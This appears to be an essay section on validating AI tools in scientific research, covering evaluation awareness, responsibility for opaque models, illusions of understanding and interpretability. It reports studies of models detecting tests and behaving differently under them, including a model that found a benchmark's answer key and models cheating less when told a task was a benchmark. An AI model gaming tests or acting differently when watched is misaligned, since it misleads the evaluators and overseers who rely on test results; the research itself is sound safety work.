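An image classifier has a narrow task, so a hospital can list the patients and machines it expects and test the classifier on each group, as researchers did when Google's mammography AI recalled too many women in London. AlphaFold's task is also narrow, and researchers can keep testing it against newly solved structures. It is less clear how well it works on altered proteins. The newer AlphaFold 3's confidence scores often stayed high after changes that would probably destroy the structure.

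A general language model accepts any text, so nobody can list every task it might be given. A high score on exam questions is weak evidence that it can extract drug doses from old case reports. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes one way to make tests more realistic. Researchers take recent conversations, remove identifying details, keep the start of each one and let the new model continue from there. In a related post, OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get such data because users' conversations are private.

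A research group can still test the model for its own purposes without the company's data, using its past case reports, from which people have already extracted the doses. The result applies only to that task, but this is also its strength, because the test in effect turns a general model into an instrument with a stated purpose and range. The group has to test the model again before using it for anything else.

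### When a model can recognise a test

A blood analyser receives no information about whether a sample is a control or a patient's, although a preservative in the control may affect the reading. AlphaFold is not told whether a protein is part of a test, and an image classifier normally receives only the image. Language models receive text, which often contains clues about whether they are being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. For users this is a measurement problem, although the term suggests a mind. If a model responds to the clues, its test results may not match its behaviour in use.

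Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the size of the mismatch as

differential = rate in tests − rate in real use

In one example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety limit for real use is 10%, so the model seems to pass. But if it schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use, its rate in real use is 25%.

Averaging over more cases cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Suppose one model behaves well in every test and never in real use, while another behaves well half the time in both. Over an equal mix of the two settings, both score 50%. Running more tests only makes the estimate of test behaviour more precise, so the evaluator has to measure behaviour in each setting separately. A non-commutable reference sample poses the same difficulty, except that a model may respond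 to signs of the test's purpose as well as to its material.

A model that recognizes a test can also look up the answers. In March 2026 Anthropic reported such a case with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model inferred from the unusually specific questions that they came from a benchmark, identified which one, found the answer key and used it. A score obtained this way does not measure how well the model does research.

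**How well models detect tests.** Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked them which were tests. The researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a question that worked well for one model could work badly for another. They scored the models by area under the curve (AUC), where guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors.

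The result depends partly on which model was in the conversation, a factor that explained 11% of the variation in scores. All the models tended to judge conversations with Claude as more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini. The examples of real use came from public collections, which may differ from ordinary traffic. Most importantly, Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they regard the scores as an upper limit on what a model would detect without a prompt. They did not test whether a model would act on what it detected.

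Smaller models are worse at detecting when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models, and 24 beat chance. The best scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions improved detection more than making it larger. Some of this apparent skill was only sensitivity to the prompt's format. When the researchers separated format from purpose, one model's score fell from 0.68 to 0.51, barely better than guessing.

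Models also produce unprompted remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. In one alignment evaluation, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the later Claude Opus 4.7 made them in about 9% of transcripts. These rates are a lower limit on how often models detect tests, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it. Monitors that read what a model writes may also catch less in future. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

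Recognising a test often makes little difference to a model's behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found only limited effects on their behaviour. The same review cites contrary results, including an experiment in which such reasoning made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on information about evaluations can make it behave more safely in them even when it never says that it recognises one.

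*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a model that behaves well only when watched would be expected to do better in them. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's actual objective shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective shifted the rate in the opposite direction. A model's behaviour in a test may therefore depend more on what it infers about the test's purpose than on whether it recognises that it is being tested.

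Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models had behaved better only because they were being tested, they should have complied much more often when told the situation was real than when told about the grader. Both statements may have made them more cautious. Across the whole study, only one of 15 correlations between different measures of evaluation awareness was significant. A model's score for detecting tests is therefore a poor guide to how misleading its test results will be.

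Findings that models behave much the same when they know they are being tested may not hold for the newest models. In a blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53% of runs respectively. The result comes from a single task and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

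Most of these studies measured refusals, cheating or deception. A model that labels news reports has less opportunity to behave differently under test than an agent that can fake an analysis instead of doing it. Researchers can check both kinds of model by hiding cases with known answers among their real work, in the same format, and comparing the error rate on those cases with the error rate on real outputs they have checked by hand. Suppose the model gets 4% of 200 hidden cases wrong and 10% of 200 real ones. The 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is probably not due to chance. It might come from evaluation awareness or from hidden cases that are too easy, but either way the researchers should use 10% as the model's error rate.

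### Who answers for the tool

A geneticist on a large project may be unable to judge the statistician's code, and the statistician may be unable to judge the laboratory work. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the view, shared by many philosophers, that such teams need trust and not just reliance. A broken thermometer can disappoint its user but can't betray them the way a colleague who fakes data betrays a team. On this view, only people can be trusted in this sense, because only they can take responsibility for what they do. Training, peer review and careful records reduce the need for such trust, but they also depend on people doing them honestly.

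Instruments fit this view as long as a trustworthy person understands how they work and takes responsibility for them. Koskinen argues that opaque AI does not meet this condition, because it is not a responsible agent and neither its developers nor its users can fully understand how it reaches a result. Nobody can then take full responsibility for it, so scientists who use it depend on something that no trustworthy person can vouch for.

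Peters (2024) replies in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that responsibility does not require full understanding. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, though they often cannot explain the child's behaviour. Researchers do not fully understand their own thinking either, and the reasons they give for a conclusion may not be what led them to it. If responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for their own work. Peters adds that Koskinen's standard could let AI companies excuse themselves too easily by pointing to the opacity of their products.

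The example of the child is weaker than it looks, because a parent's duty to pay for a broken window gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says, and scientists need a reason to believe the AI's output. The comparison with researchers is better. Scientists cannot inspect other researchers' minds, so they rely on outside checks such as replication, and developers can apply similar checks to AI. Peters is right that full understanding is too high a standard.

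Peters proposes that a person can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. The maker of an image classifier and the hospital that uses it can meet this standard together, because the hospital can monitor the software and switch it off. AlphaFold's developers published their method and submitted it to blind tests, and a biologist can confirm an important prediction by experiment.

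A hosted language model's output is harder to answer for. The company controls updates but may not know that a research group is using the model to label news reports. The group knows what it needs the labels for but cannot control updates and may not notice them. Peters acknowledges that developers, companies and scientists have not yet agreed on how to record design choices and show that a system suits a particular scientific task. Until they do, scientists can answer for the model's output only if they keep the means to check it, such as a record of the version and a hand-checked sample.

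### Reliable answers and false understanding

A tool can meet all these conditions and still mislead scientists about how much they know. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett describe three ways this can happen. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon because an AI predicts it well, as when a biologist with an accurate AlphaFold structure thinks they know why the protein folds that way. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can test. And they may treat AI as having no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

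Messeri and Crockett also worry that a field whose researchers adopt the same tools will concentrate on the questions and methods that suit those tools. This could make errors harder to find. Ten laboratories that use the same language model may agree because they share its mistake, whereas one laboratory's biased results would stand out if the others used different methods.

Computational reliabilism explains when a scientist is justified in believing a result, but not when the scientist understands it, so it does not address the worry that scientists who use AI will overestimate their own understanding. Its defenders could reply that scientists have always relied on knowledge they did not work out themselves, and that few people who use a statistical test could derive it. Messeri and Crockett base their argument on earlier psychology research, not an experiment on scientists, so their paper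 does not establish that AI makes the problem worse than other tools do. But the risk seems greater with a language model, because it gives a fluent explanation along with its answer. A research group can test its understanding by predicting what should happen under new conditions before asking the model.

### Opening the box

For some tasks, scientists can avoid the difficulties caused by opacity by choosing a transparent model. Peters cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who found that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. Transparent models help much less with images, protein sequences or ordinary text, where the useful features are hard to write down.

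*Interpretability* research studies how a trained network produces its outputs. If it revealed the network's general rules, scientists could judge where those rules should hold, as they do with a simulation. Duede points out that most methods available in 2022 explained only how a network responds to particular inputs, and that some explanations were fragile. A map of the pixels that influenced one diagnosis does not show which future scans the network will get wrong.

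Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that looking inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and a doctor who refused to use any such machine would have little more than a stethoscope. According to Shen, users need to be able to run the model whenever they like, so that they can collect evidence about its behaviour on the cases they care about. An explanation can help when test data are scarce or when users cannot say exactly what they want from the model, but users then have to decide whether to trust the explanation.

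Shen's argument assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input and settings. It therefore works well for AlphaFold and for an installed image classifier, whose behaviour stays fixed between updates. Users of a hosted model cannot count on that consistency, since the company may replace the model between the test and the work. Tests also have to represent real use, which is harder to ensure if the model responds to signs of testing. Evidence from inside a model could add most in these situations.

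Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because a model that is capable of deception and recognises tests could appear harmless until its release. With this access, evaluators can look for signs that the model recognises a test even when its text doesn't show it, or alter the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic, whose researchers found internal signs that a model had recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

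Kaplan's experiment provides more direct support. The internal readings of Qwen3.5-9B shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice in its training rose, even though its answers looked unchanged with reasoning on. Someone who could only ask the model questions in that normal setting would have missed the shift. But switching off reasoning also revealed it, so a wider range of behavioural tests can sometimes detect such changes without internal access.

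A program that interprets a model's internal activity can be wrong, so researchers have to validate it on models whose internal changes they know about from another source, as Kaplan did by setting the share of harmful advice in advance. Scientists who use a hosted model usually cannot run such a program on it, so they have to rely on tests of its behaviour, or on the company and any evaluators it lets in.
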